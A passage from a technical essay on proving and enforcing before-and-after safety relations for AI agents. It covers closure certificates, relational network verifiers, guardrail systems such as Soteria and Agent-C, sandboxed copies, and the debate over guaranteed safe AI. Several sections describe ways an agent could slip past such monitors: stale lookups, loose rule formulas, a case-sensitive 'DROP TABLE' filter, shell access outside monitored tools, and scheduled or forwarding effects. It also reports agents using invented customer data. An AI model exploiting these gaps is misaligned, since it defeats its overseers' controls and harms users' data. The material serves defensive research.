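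The step condition relies on the bounds for the network's output, which hold for charges from 45 to 100. The invariant guarantees that the charge stays in this range, because it starts between 50 and 100 and falls by at most 5. The verifier therefore needs to analyse the network only once, over the whole range. A 40-step run would also need only one analysis, over charges from 10 to 100.

The relation R cannot be the invariant here. If the robot has already lost 5 units, R holds but may fail after one more step. The invariant has to include the counter to rule out another step at that point. In general, the hard part of the proof is finding a stronger relation that every step preserves.

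Hosseini and colleagues search for ordinary invariants, which are sets of states that a run can never leave. One search starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds the states that can follow, until no new ones appear. The other starts from all possible states and narrows them down by repeatedly applying the system's step. If the environment model includes a frozen copy of the initial state, an ordinary invariant of the enlarged system is a two-state invariant of the original. For an agent with memory, the invariant must also describe the memory, since the same observation can lead to different actions.

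### Transition invariants and closure certificates

A two-state invariant compares the current state with the initial one. In 2004, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko introduced a broader concept, the *transition invariant*, which is a relation that holds between any state in a run and every later state of that run. For the battery, one transition invariant is that the later charge is at least 0.8 lower than the earlier charge.

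Transition invariants can prove that a run ends. If the robot had no step counter and ran until its battery was empty, it would take at most 125 steps, because the charge starts at 100 or less and falls by at least 0.8 each step. Podelski and Rybalchenko's general condition is that the transition invariant be a finite union of relations, none of which allows an infinite chain. If the stopping rule doesn't already limit the number of steps, a proof of R needs such an argument, because an agent that never stops would still satisfy the start, step and stop conditions.

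Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, express a transition invariant as a numerical function T(x, y), so that software can search for it. Here x′ stands for a state that can follow x in one step. A closure certificate meets these conditions:

- T(x, x′) ≥ 0 for every step from x to x′.
- If T(x′, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.
- T(x₀, xᵤ) ≤ −ξ for every initial state x₀ and unsafe state xᵤ, where ξ is a fixed positive number.

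The conditions on steps imply, by induction, that T(x, y) is at least 0 whenever a run can get from x to y. T(x, y) is negative when x is initial and y is unsafe, so no run can get from an initial state to an unsafe one. The same argument proves R if T(s₀, s′) is negative whenever an initial state s₀ and a stopping state s′ violate R.

For the battery, T can be the number of steps between two states minus the charge lost between them:

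T((e, t), (e₁, t₁)) = (t₁ − t) − (e − e₁).

One step uses at most 1 unit, so T is at least 0 for a single step. Adding a step at the beginning raises the number of steps by 1 and the loss by at most 1, so T cannot become negative. If the robot stopped after five steps and had lost 5.1 units or more, T would be −0.1 or less, so the certificate rules out such a loss.

Comparing two states can simplify proofs even for ordinary safety requirements. In an example from Murali and colleagues, a system may start in state 1, 3 or 5, always moves to state 0 and must avoid states 2 and 4. A *barrier certificate*, the standard tool for such proofs, is a function of one state that must be positive at the unsafe states and zero or negative at the initial ones. No quadratic function works here because the initial and unsafe states alternate, but the linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate.

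The drawback is that T has twice as many variables. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 126 terms in five variables and 1,001 in ten. Murali and colleagues find the coefficients with existing sum-of-squares optimisers and solvers for logical constraints over numbers.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to act as certificates. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a method by Nadali and colleagues (2024) for systems whose equations are unknown. Training can check the conditions only at sampled pairs of states. To cover the pairs in between, a proof also needs, for example, a limit on how much the system and the certificate can change between neighbouring samples.

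### Checking one decision at a time

If someone has already proved a general control rule safe, a verifier may only need to check that the network follows it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer call their version of this approach VerSAILLE (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, 2024). Their main example is a car with adaptive cruise control that must never hit the car in front.

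The method has three steps:

1. An engineer proves that a broad set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe for trips of any length. For the car, braking at full strength is always in the envelope, and coasting or accelerating is in it under certain conditions.
2. Software turns the envelope into a formula that relates the values before a control decision to the values after it. The formula states which new acceleration is acceptable for the current distance and relative speed.
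3. A network verifier checks the formula for every input that satisfies the envelope's invariant.

If the network passes, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network. The formula in the second step is a before-and-after relation for a single decision. It includes a frame condition: the decision may change the acceleration but not the distance or the speed.

The guarantee for the whole trip is that the distance stays above 0, which is a requirement on each state by itself. To prove a relation between a later state and the initial one, the engineer could store the initial values in logical variables, as in a Hoare triple, and use an invariant that mentions them. The network verifier would then have to check the formula for all initial values that the invariant allows.

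Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but these formulas often contain products and powers. For example, a car's stopping distance depends on the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which divides such a problem into linear ones and checks possible counterexamples exactly. They applied it to cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and steering. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and, for unsafe scenarios, listed all the regions with counterexamples. The tools that unroll the loop could not guarantee safety for unlimited time because their approximation errors were too large.

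### Verifiers that compare two runs of a network

R concerns a single run, so proving it requires only one copy of the network. Comparing that run with inaction also requires a second copy of the environment, but not of the network, because the agent does nothing in the second run. Hyperproperties that compare a network's responses to two different inputs require a second copy of the network.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the direct method of duplicating the network and analysing the pair as one larger network. Exact analysis of this larger network can be very slow. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, note that k runs of a network with n ReLUs can require n × k switches, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with that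 number.

Analysing the two runs separately takes less computation but can fail for the same reason as separate intervals for the battery. Banerjee and Singh give the example of two images, each of which the network misclassifies after some small distortion. Even if no single distortion makes the network misclassify both, separate analyses cannot prove this, because each image has a harmful distortion of its own.

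*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that tracks the differences between the runs directly. If a neuron has the value y in one run and ŷ in the other, SABRE computes bounds on y − ŷ as well as on y and ŷ separately. When the bounds are too wide, it splits the problem into separate cases for positive and negative differences. In a tiny example, splitting on the sign of a single neuron's input bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of the difference narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

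SABRE starts with an existing verifier, RaVeN, and splits the problem into cases only if RaVeN fails. Fukuda and colleagues tested verifiers on 817 problems that involved checking whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. The table shows how many problems the verifiers solved.

| Network's task | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
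|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Handwritten digits | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

Together they solved 319 problems, or 39%. Tracking differences was not always best: on the small photographs, splitting on individual neurons added up to 31 solved problems, compared with SABRE's 23. In each problem, the network ran only once per input, with no environment or sequence of actions.

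### Run times for agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues report results for the full loop of policy and environment. In one test, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft in unpredictable wind. Its policy has two recurrent layers (layers with memory) of 32 units each. The table shows how many seconds each method takes to determine whether the craft's tilt is always under 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The table includes two earlier methods, by Akintunde and colleagues (2019) and by Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023).

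| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | Under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 7 | Over 10,000 | 148 | 101 |
| 10 | Over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

The newest method is much faster, but its running time still rises about eightfold between five steps and ten. If it kept rising at that rate, proving the relation for a 50-step run would take more than a century. In another test, with two or four agents and layers of only 8 units, the running time also grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

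Proofs by induction avoid this growth when they succeed. For a cart that balances a pole, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole upright indefinitely. They checked four limits on the pole's angle, and each check took less than 12 seconds. However, the size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. For a policy with the same number of units in a single layer, two of the four checks ran past the limit of 10,000 seconds.

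All these requirements concern single states. A before-and-after relation would add a frozen copy or an equivalent, so its proof would probably take longer.

### The distance to language models

The networks in these loop proofs have dozens of units, while language models have billions of parameters. An agent also runs its language model many times for each action, because the model produces one token at a time. If a mail agent takes 50 actions and writes 200 tokens for each, a verifier would have to unroll 10,000 runs of the model.

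Language models also contain operations that these methods do not handle well. For example, they turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which has no straight pieces. Athavale and colleagues had to develop a linear approximation of softmax because leading verifiers did not support it, even though their small classifier had only one softmax layer, at the end. Most language models also use softmax inside every layer and multiply its results by other quantities that depend on the input.

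The initial states are harder to describe too. A battery's possible charges form an interval, but a mailbox can contain messages with any text, including instructions written to mislead the agent. The environment model would have to cover the mail server, the search service and the people who use the mailbox. The proof would apply to the real system only to the extent that this model is accurate.

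Even unlimited computing power might not yield a proof, because the relation might be false for the language model alone. Softmax gives every token a probability above 0, so an agent that samples from these probabilities has some chance of writing the command that archives the whole mailbox. A specification that must hold for every possible run then fails, however well the developers have trained the model. Operators can exclude unlikely tokens or always take the most likely one, but a proof would then have to show that the remaining tokens can never produce the harmful command for any mailbox.

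The verifier can prove the step condition without analysing the network if another program blocks every action that would break the invariant. The proof then needs only that program's code and the environment model. Zhu and colleagues did this for small controllers in 2019, after finding that the network verifiers of the time were ineffective for runs of unlimited length. For a pendulum that must stay upright, they replaced the network with a formula that multiplies the angle and the angular speed each by a constant and adds the results. They found an invariant for the formula and then put the network back in control, with the formula taking over whenever the network's next action would take the pendulum outside the invariant. The formula never had to intervene in their pendulum simulations. Across their experiments, the extra checks typically added a few percent to the running time.

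## Checking and enforcing the relation for language-model agents

A language model only produces text, and a separate program, the tool runner, carries out the tool calls in that text. Developers can therefore leave the model unverified and prove properties of the tool runner, the tools and the agent's plan. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes such a design, in which the model generates candidate actions and a small verified program controls which of them take effect.

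For the mail task, a very simple tool runner could carry out searches and the call move(17, Archive), refuse everything else, and accept no calls after the fifth. Each call costs one credit. Three clauses of the mail relation then hold whatever the model outputs: the other messages stay where they are, the agent sends nothing, and the balance falls by at most five credits. The remaining clause, that the invoice ends up in the archive, can still fail because the model may never make the move call. The tool runner can detect this at the end of the run, but it cannot make the model move the invoice.

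Those rules fit a single task, but a customer-service agent gets a different request each time. Its developers therefore need rules that cover every request, and the agent needs help finding a sequence of actions that the rules permit.

### How Soteria checks a plan

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a proof about the agent's plan with a monitor that checks each tool call. Before the agent handles any request, a language model reads the company's policy and the tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of specification, which a person then corrects:

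- A *tool contract* has a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number.
- A *policy specification* is a formula about the sequence of tool calls. For an airline, one such formula requires that before every call cancel(x), an earlier call noFlown(x) has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of reservation x.

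When a request comes in, Soteria takes these steps:

1. *Write a plan.* The language model writes a guarded transition system, which is a graph of stages connected by arrows. An arrow can carry a tool call and a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may follow the arrow. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is at most 24. Plans can include ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures.
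2. *Compute the symbolic state.* For each stage, Soteria builds a formula Σ that covers all the values the plan's variables could have there. If an arrow has guard g and its tool has postcondition Q, the formula for the next stage is Σ ∧ g ∧ Q. If several arrows lead to the same stage, Soteria joins their formulas with "or".
3. *Keep a call log.* The proof also tracks the order of the calls, their inputs and results, and which tools' outputs went into each variable. These records are history variables.
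4. *Prove the plan.* Dafny, the verification language mentioned earlier for its "old" notation, checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every policy formula is true wherever the plan can end.
5. *Repair the plan.* If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.

The example plan fails at step 4. It can finish with a call to cancel in the log but no call to noFlown, so Dafny rejects it before the agent touches the reservation. Plans cannot contain loops, so a plan that searches up to four times has to include four separate searches.

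A proof about the plan doesn't guarantee what the model will do, because the model receives the plan as a flowchart and may call other tools. The monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the log of the actual run and evaluates the policy formulas. If the call would violate one, the monitor blocks it and gives the model the reason. After a permitted call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result doesn't satisfy it, the monitor halts the run, because the proof assumed the postcondition would hold.

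Rules about future actions are harder for the monitor to enforce. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor can detect a missing read only when the run ends, and by then the file has changed. The plan's proof helps because it shows in advance that every route through the plan includes reading the file back.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 airline reservation tasks and 114 retail order tasks came from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. The comparison systems were an agent without guardrails and three other guardrail systems. Soteria's agents broke no rules, while the most compliant alternative followed all the rules in 93% of tasks.

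Each cell of the table gives three percentages: tasks completed without guardrails, tasks completed without guardrails or violations, and tasks completed with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 / 34.0 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 20.2 / 35.1 | 11.6 / 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 / 28.0 / 62.0 | 37.7 / 34.2 / 45.6 | 14.0 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 30.0 / 70.0 | 38.6 / 31.6 / 56.1 | 16.3 / 4.7 / 9.3 |
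| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 / 52.0 / 88.0 | 53.5 / 46.5 / 90.4 | 30.2 / 11.6 / 18.6 |

Counting only tasks without a violation, Soteria beat the best alternative for every model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Much of this gain seems to come from the plan's guidance. In the retail tasks, Opus without guardrails often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required kind of change in 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with 100% with Soteria's plans.

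The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so the perfect compliance record follows from the design. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the formulas may fit these tasks better than new tasks.

Without the monitor, agents with verified plans kept all the rules in only 80% of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. The success figures are also less certain than they appear in the table, because each comes from one attempt per task. In a separate test with five runs and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks and AgentSpec, another guardrail system, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

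### Adding a frame to the contracts

Soteria's contracts describe a tool's inputs and outputs, and its policies describe the sequence of calls. Neither covers the parts of the database that a call does not return. Soteria's four email rules require a subject, a body, an @ sign in the address, and that the agent read an email before deleting it. An agent that read and then deleted every message in the mailbox would satisfy all four.

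Two of the airline rules do compare old and new values. The agent may not change the number of passengers, and it may add bags but not remove them. The monitor compares the new value in the call with the old value from an earlier lookup, which may be out of date. Suppose a reservation had two bags when the agent looked it up, and the passenger has since added two more on the airline's website. If the agent now sets the total to three, it removes a bag without breaking the rule as the monitor checks it.

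To prove the mail relation from contracts, each contract has to describe the state before and after the call, including what stays the same. In the following contracts, a prime marks the value after one call:

- move(m, f) requires b ≥ 1 and ensures that folder′(m) = f, folder′(k) = folder(k) for every k ≠ m, sent′ = sent, and b′ = b − 1.
- search(q) requires b ≥ 1 and ensures that folder′ = folder, sent′ = sent, and b′ = b − 1.

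The symbolic state must also include the mailbox and a frozen copy of its initial values. For a plan that searches once and then archives the invoice, the proof goes as follows:

| After | folder | sent | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | folder₀ | sent₀ | b₀ |
| search | folder₀ | sent₀ | b₀ − 1 |
| move(17, Archive) | folder₀, except that 17 is in Archive | sent₀ | b₀ − 2 |

The last row implies the mail relation for every mailbox with at least two credits. If the plan instead moved whichever message r the search returned, the proof would fail, because the contract for search does not ensure that r is 17. Adding the guard r = 17 would fix this.

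These contracts must correctly describe the real tools, and Soteria's proofs assume that they do. The monitor would detect an error returned by `move`, but not a call that returned the right answer and also deleted message 18. Checking the clause about the other messages requires either snapshots from before and after the call or a proof about the tool's code. The mail service's operator could supply such a proof, but a customer can usually only test the service from outside. The clause also assumes that nobody else changes the mailbox during the call.

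### Agent-C's rules about order and current state

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which has a small language for rules about tool calls. Suppose that the mail agent may send messages only after it has archived the invoice. In Agent-C, the rule could be

`Before(send(message = c), True, move(message = m, folder = f), m == 17 && f == "Archive")`

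This rule requires the agent to make a call that moves message 17 to the archive before it makes any call to send. Other rules can require a later call, require two calls in sequence, or restrict every call to a tool. For example, `Forall(move(message = m), m == 17)` forbids moving any message except 17.

Agent-C translates the rules and the calls so far into logic. When the model proposes a call, an automated solver checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules after that call. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can restart generation from the beginning of the rejected call if the model's token probabilities are available, but with most commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt.

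A rule can also look up the current state just before a call. In one example, a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account, and Agent-C checks the order's actual payment method. Unlike a value from an old lookup, this information is current as long as no other process changes it between the check and the call, which Kamath and colleagues explicitly assume.

Rules in Agent-C cannot refer to the state after the proposed call, because that state does not exist yet. They also cannot directly compare states looked up at two different times, although they can use the output of an earlier call. Enforcing the mail relation would therefore require a read-only call at the start to record the folders and a rule that predicts each later call's effect from its inputs. This prediction needs the same frame clauses as the contract for move.

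### Agents that can propose changes but not make them

Checking each agent's calls separately can fail when several agents share resources. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One tries to make a $45,000 purchase and the other a $60,000 purchase. Each purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it. If both agents check the budget before either one pays, both purchases go through.

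In Sterling's design, agents can read only the part of the state they need and cannot change any of it. They send proposals to a single program, the meta-agent, which can read the whole state and checks proposals one at a time. It applies a proposal only if the resulting state would satisfy every invariant, and it records each decision in a log that nobody can edit. Sterling proves that the invariants hold even if an attacker controls the proposals.

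Each invariant in the budget example concerns a single state. If the state also includes a frozen copy of s₀, the same check can enforce a two-state invariant, such as "every message except 17 is in its initial folder". The meta-agent would block any proposal to archive the whole mailbox, regardless of which agent made it or why.

The theorem is about the design and does not guarantee that the list of invariants is complete. Sterling points out that the system will enforce even a badly chosen invariant, and he recommends an additional layer of monitoring because real software has bugs. Koomullil inserted unsafe actions in a test with a controlled file system. A formally verified checker blocked 67% of them and no harmless actions, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The checker missed the other unsafe actions because its list of conditions lacked the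 ones that would have ruled them out.

### Running the agent on a copy

The most direct way to enforce a before-and-after relation is to let the agent work on a copy and to change the real data only if the result is acceptable:

1. Save the initial state s₀ and make a copy for the agent.
2. Let the agent finish its run on the copy, then take away its access.
3. Compute the state diff between s₀ and the copy's final state s′.
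4. Check R(s₀, s′).
5. If R holds, commit the run by applying the diff to the real data. Otherwise, discard the copy.

Comparing the initial and final states needs no contracts for the tools, because the diff shows what the tools actually did. It also permits harmless temporary changes, which a check on every step might forbid.

Copying often takes little time or storage, since many databases and file systems can make snapshots that share unchanged data with the original. Discarded runs can use more computing resources. If 15% of runs break the relation and the agent tries again after each failure, it needs 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 runs per task on average, or about 18% more model calls. The average would be higher if agents tend to repeat the same mistake on the same task.

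Discarding the copy cannot undo actions that affect things outside it, such as sending an email. The tool runner can hold outgoing mail until the commit, and R can then limit which emails are sent. But if the task is to ask the supplier a question and act on the reply, the email must be sent before the agent can continue.

Each search costs a credit even if the tool runner later discards the run. If an agent uses four credits per attempt and succeeds on the third, it has spent twelve, but the comparison for the last attempt shows only four. The spending limit must therefore cover all attempts together, and the tool runner must check it before each paid call. Discarding a run also does not retrieve text that the agent has pasted into an outside search service.

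Other people may change the real mailbox while the agent works on its copy. If a colleague deletes message 16 during that time, replacing the real mailbox with the copy would bring the message back. Applying only the agent's diff preserves the deletion, since the diff contains no change to message 16. If the tool runner locks the mailbox during the commit, it can check whether R holds between the states just before and just after the commit, so that the colleague's earlier changes are not attributed to the agent.

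Applying the diff is still risky if the agent's decision depended on something that has since changed. For example, the colleague may have added a note that invoice 17 is in dispute and should stay in the Inbox. A safer tool runner also records what the agent read and repeats the run if any of it has changed. In a busy mailbox, it may repeat the run many times. Two agents with separate diffs can also exceed a shared budget, as in Sterling's example, so the tool runner must commit one diff at a time and recheck the budget before each one.

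The copy must also behave like the original. Agent-Diff's replicas of four office services show that testers can build such copies, but a replica may lack the user's settings. If the copy lacks the real mailbox's rule that notifies the supplier about archived invoices, the diff will look correct, but committing the changes to the real mailbox will send the notice.

Operators can combine the methods by running the agent on a copy for changes they can undo and checking every payment and outgoing message before the agent sends it.

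### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two fairly small open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Before each action, the same model acted as a verifier and could reject the action up to three times. The verifier reportedly intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, and it multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

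This does not show that enforcement made the agents fail, because even without a verifier they completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks without a violation. Overall task success hardly changed either. For the larger model on the retail tasks, it was 21.2% without a verifier and 21.5% with one that knew the company's policy. Runs with a verifier rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

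The verifier also missed many violations. On the retail tasks, an audit found that the larger model had used invented or unsupported data, such as a made-up customer name and postcode, in 93.7% of runs across all three agent designs. Yet the policy-aware verifier intervened in at most 157 of 345 runs, so the headline figure of 94% cannot mean that it prevented nearly all violations. After three rejections, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. Soteria's record of where each value came from is a more direct defence against invented data, because a program can check it without a language model.

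Agent-C's results are more favourable. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the rules. Agent-C raised the success rate from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks, and from 38.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5 on airline tasks. In 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, Sonnet did what the customer wanted in 29% of runs without guardrails and in none with Agent-C. Agents based on the open model Qwen3-32B took 44% longer with Agent-C.

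On Toolathlon, enforcement had a clear cost for the strongest model. Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria, but 44.2% of its runs without guardrails contained a violation. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a run with a violation costs v. The two options are equally good when

0.302 − 0.442v = 0.186,

which gives v ≈ 0.26. Soteria is therefore worthwhile if a violation costs more than about a quarter of what a completed task is worth. Many Toolathlon violations were procedural, such as failing to read a file back after writing it, and may cost less than that. Deleting a customer's records would cost far more.

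In the SABENCH experiment, telling agents to ask for confirmation also reduced both violations and the number of completed tasks. The studies differ in their models, rules and tasks, so they don't establish how much enforcement generally reduces task completion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. The claim about the verifier tax is based on a single study.

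### What people still have to check

People have to check that the formal rules match the policy's meaning. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it wrote rules for Agent-C. On ordinary retail tasks, its rules led to the same success rate as handwritten rules. But that test included no malicious customers, so it doesn't show that the two sets of rules would block the same harmful calls.

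Careful review can miss errors too. One of Soteria's airline rules is meant to limit compensation to $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula allows either amount regardless of the flight's status, and another rule requires only that the flight be cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without violating either formula. A rule against destroying database tables matches only the words "DROP TABLE" in capitals, but databases accept the same command in lower case. Reviewers can find such gaps by writing example runs that the policy forbids and checking whether the formulas reject them.

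People also have to test whether the tool contracts are accurate and whether the diff covers all the data used in R. They have to make sure that the agent can make changes only through the tools that the monitor checks. If the mail agent can run shell commands with the user's password, it can archive the whole mailbox without calling any of those tools.

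## Whether the state description covers what matters

A relation can constrain only the variables that its state description includes. The mail relation, for example, cannot protect the "unread" marks, which its state description omits. This is the most serious objection to before-and-after specifications, because better proofs and stricter enforcement cannot fix it. A proof would only show that every run satisfies the same incomplete relation.

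### From the world to the recorded state

Let w stand for everything about the world at one moment, and let α(w) be the state that the specification records. In the mail example, α keeps the folders, the sent messages and the credit balance, and discards everything else. If a run takes the world from w to w′, the check evaluates

R(α(w), α(w′)).

Here, a change from w to w′ is acceptable if the people it affects would agree to it. A relation R on recorded states can match their judgement exactly only if any two changes with the same initial and final states under α are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. R either permits both changes or rules out both, so if only one is acceptable, R is wrong about one of them.

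A specification can miss harm when its state description is too coarse. Suppose the agent archives invoice 17 and also creates a rule that forwards all future mail to a stranger. If the state records only folders, sent messages and the balance, the final state is the same as if the agent had only archived the invoice. Changing the relation between initial and final states cannot separate the two runs, so the state has to include forwarding rules.

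The opposite error is to make α too fine. Suppose the state includes every field in the mail server's database, and each search updates the time the server last scanned each message. A relation that requires all other fields to stay the same would then fail every run that includes a search.

The table shows the verdicts for three state descriptions. In each case, the relation lets the invoice move and the balance fall by up to five credits, and requires every other recorded variable to keep its value.

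| Run | Folders, sent messages and balance | Also rules and "unread" marks | Every database field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, then moves invoice 17 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Also marks message 18 as read | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Also adds a forwarding rule | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Only the middle description gives the right verdict on all three runs.

Recording too much state is safer than recording too little, because the relation can exempt unneeded variables, such as the scan times, but cannot recover information that α has discarded. However, the specification lets the agent change an exempt variable in any way, as with Agent-Diff's ignored fields, and even a timestamp can matter. For example, if the server deletes messages that nobody has opened for a year, an agent can cause a deletion by altering a message's "last opened" date.

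### Effects that come after the run

A complete record of the mailbox at the end of the run can still miss future harm, such as a deletion of message 18 that the agent has scheduled for midnight.

One remedy is to add a variable, *pending*, for everything that can act after the agent has stopped. It would include scheduled jobs, running processes, mail rules, queued messages and any access the agent has given to others. The relation can then require

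pending′ = pending.

If the user asked for a reminder on Friday, the specification's author can allow that one addition to the list of scheduled jobs. Each entry has to record what the job does and when it runs, because otherwise the agent could rewrite an existing job without changing the list.

Running processes are harder to describe than scheduled jobs, since no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. The operator can avoid the problem by ending every process the agent started and withdrawing the agent's access before taking the final snapshot. Only jobs approved in advance would keep running.

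Another remedy is to check what follows from the final state. Let F(s′) be the set of states that could follow within 24 hours if the agent did nothing more. The specification then requires R(s, t) for every t in F(s′). A tester can approximate this on a copy of the mailbox by moving the clock forward a day and letting the jobs run. The test would reveal the midnight deletion but miss one scheduled for next week. It could also miss a rule that deletes any message containing "overdue" if no such message arrives during the test. The *pending* variable covers both cases.

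An auditor can also take the final snapshot a day later. This reveals effects that nobody thought to model, but by then message 18 is gone, and the snapshot also includes a day of other people's changes. A late snapshot is therefore useful as a second check, if the operator has kept a backup.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to prove what an AI system will do to the world around it. Their approach has three parts:

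- a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect its environment;
- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model.

Without a world model, a verifier can relate an AI system's inputs only to its outputs. It could show that the mail agent issues the command move(17, Archive), but not that message 18 stays where it is. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A verifier can also guarantee properties of the system's outputs without analyzing the neural network, as in the designs where a verified program checks each tool call.

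Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification. It does not have to predict them exactly. One of their stronger options is a "sound abstraction", which in its simplest form, without probabilities, means:

If the world can go from w to w′, the model must allow a step from α(w) to α(w′).

Suppose the mail server sometimes notifies the supplier when an invoice reaches the archive. A model in which moving a message never changes *sent* is unsound because it rules out these notices, while a model that allows a notice but doesn't require one is sound. A model in which any message can change folder at any moment is also sound, but it can't be used to prove that message 18 stays in Receipts.

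A sound model can still omit a variable that matters. Suppose the agent pastes the text of a receipt into a search service, and the company that runs it keeps the text. This may never affect the folders, the sent messages or the balance, so a model of those three variables can be sound and leave out the leak. Someone has to notice that the leak matters and add a variable for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model in three ways. Their first answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

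(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to establish ε from evidence about the real environment.

Their second answer is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a system can correct its plan as it goes and needs to predict only the consequences of the actions it chooses. But a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do, in a form people can inspect.

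Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a reviewer check the list of variables for omissions, though the assumptions may still be false.

### The critics and the reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs will not give strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world in the near term. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the software on board the Perseverance rover, but this did not cover the rover's landing on Mars or a defective transistor in its computer. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

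Dickson adds that nobody can model or measure the most worrying threats in enough detail. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person, he argues, you would have to simulate a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

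Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues more generally in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders still have to convince everyone else that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world because that would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty. Young likewise argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical.

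Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model cannot predict the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none can, she argues, the virus cannot infect people, so there is no need to simulate a human body. The test would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

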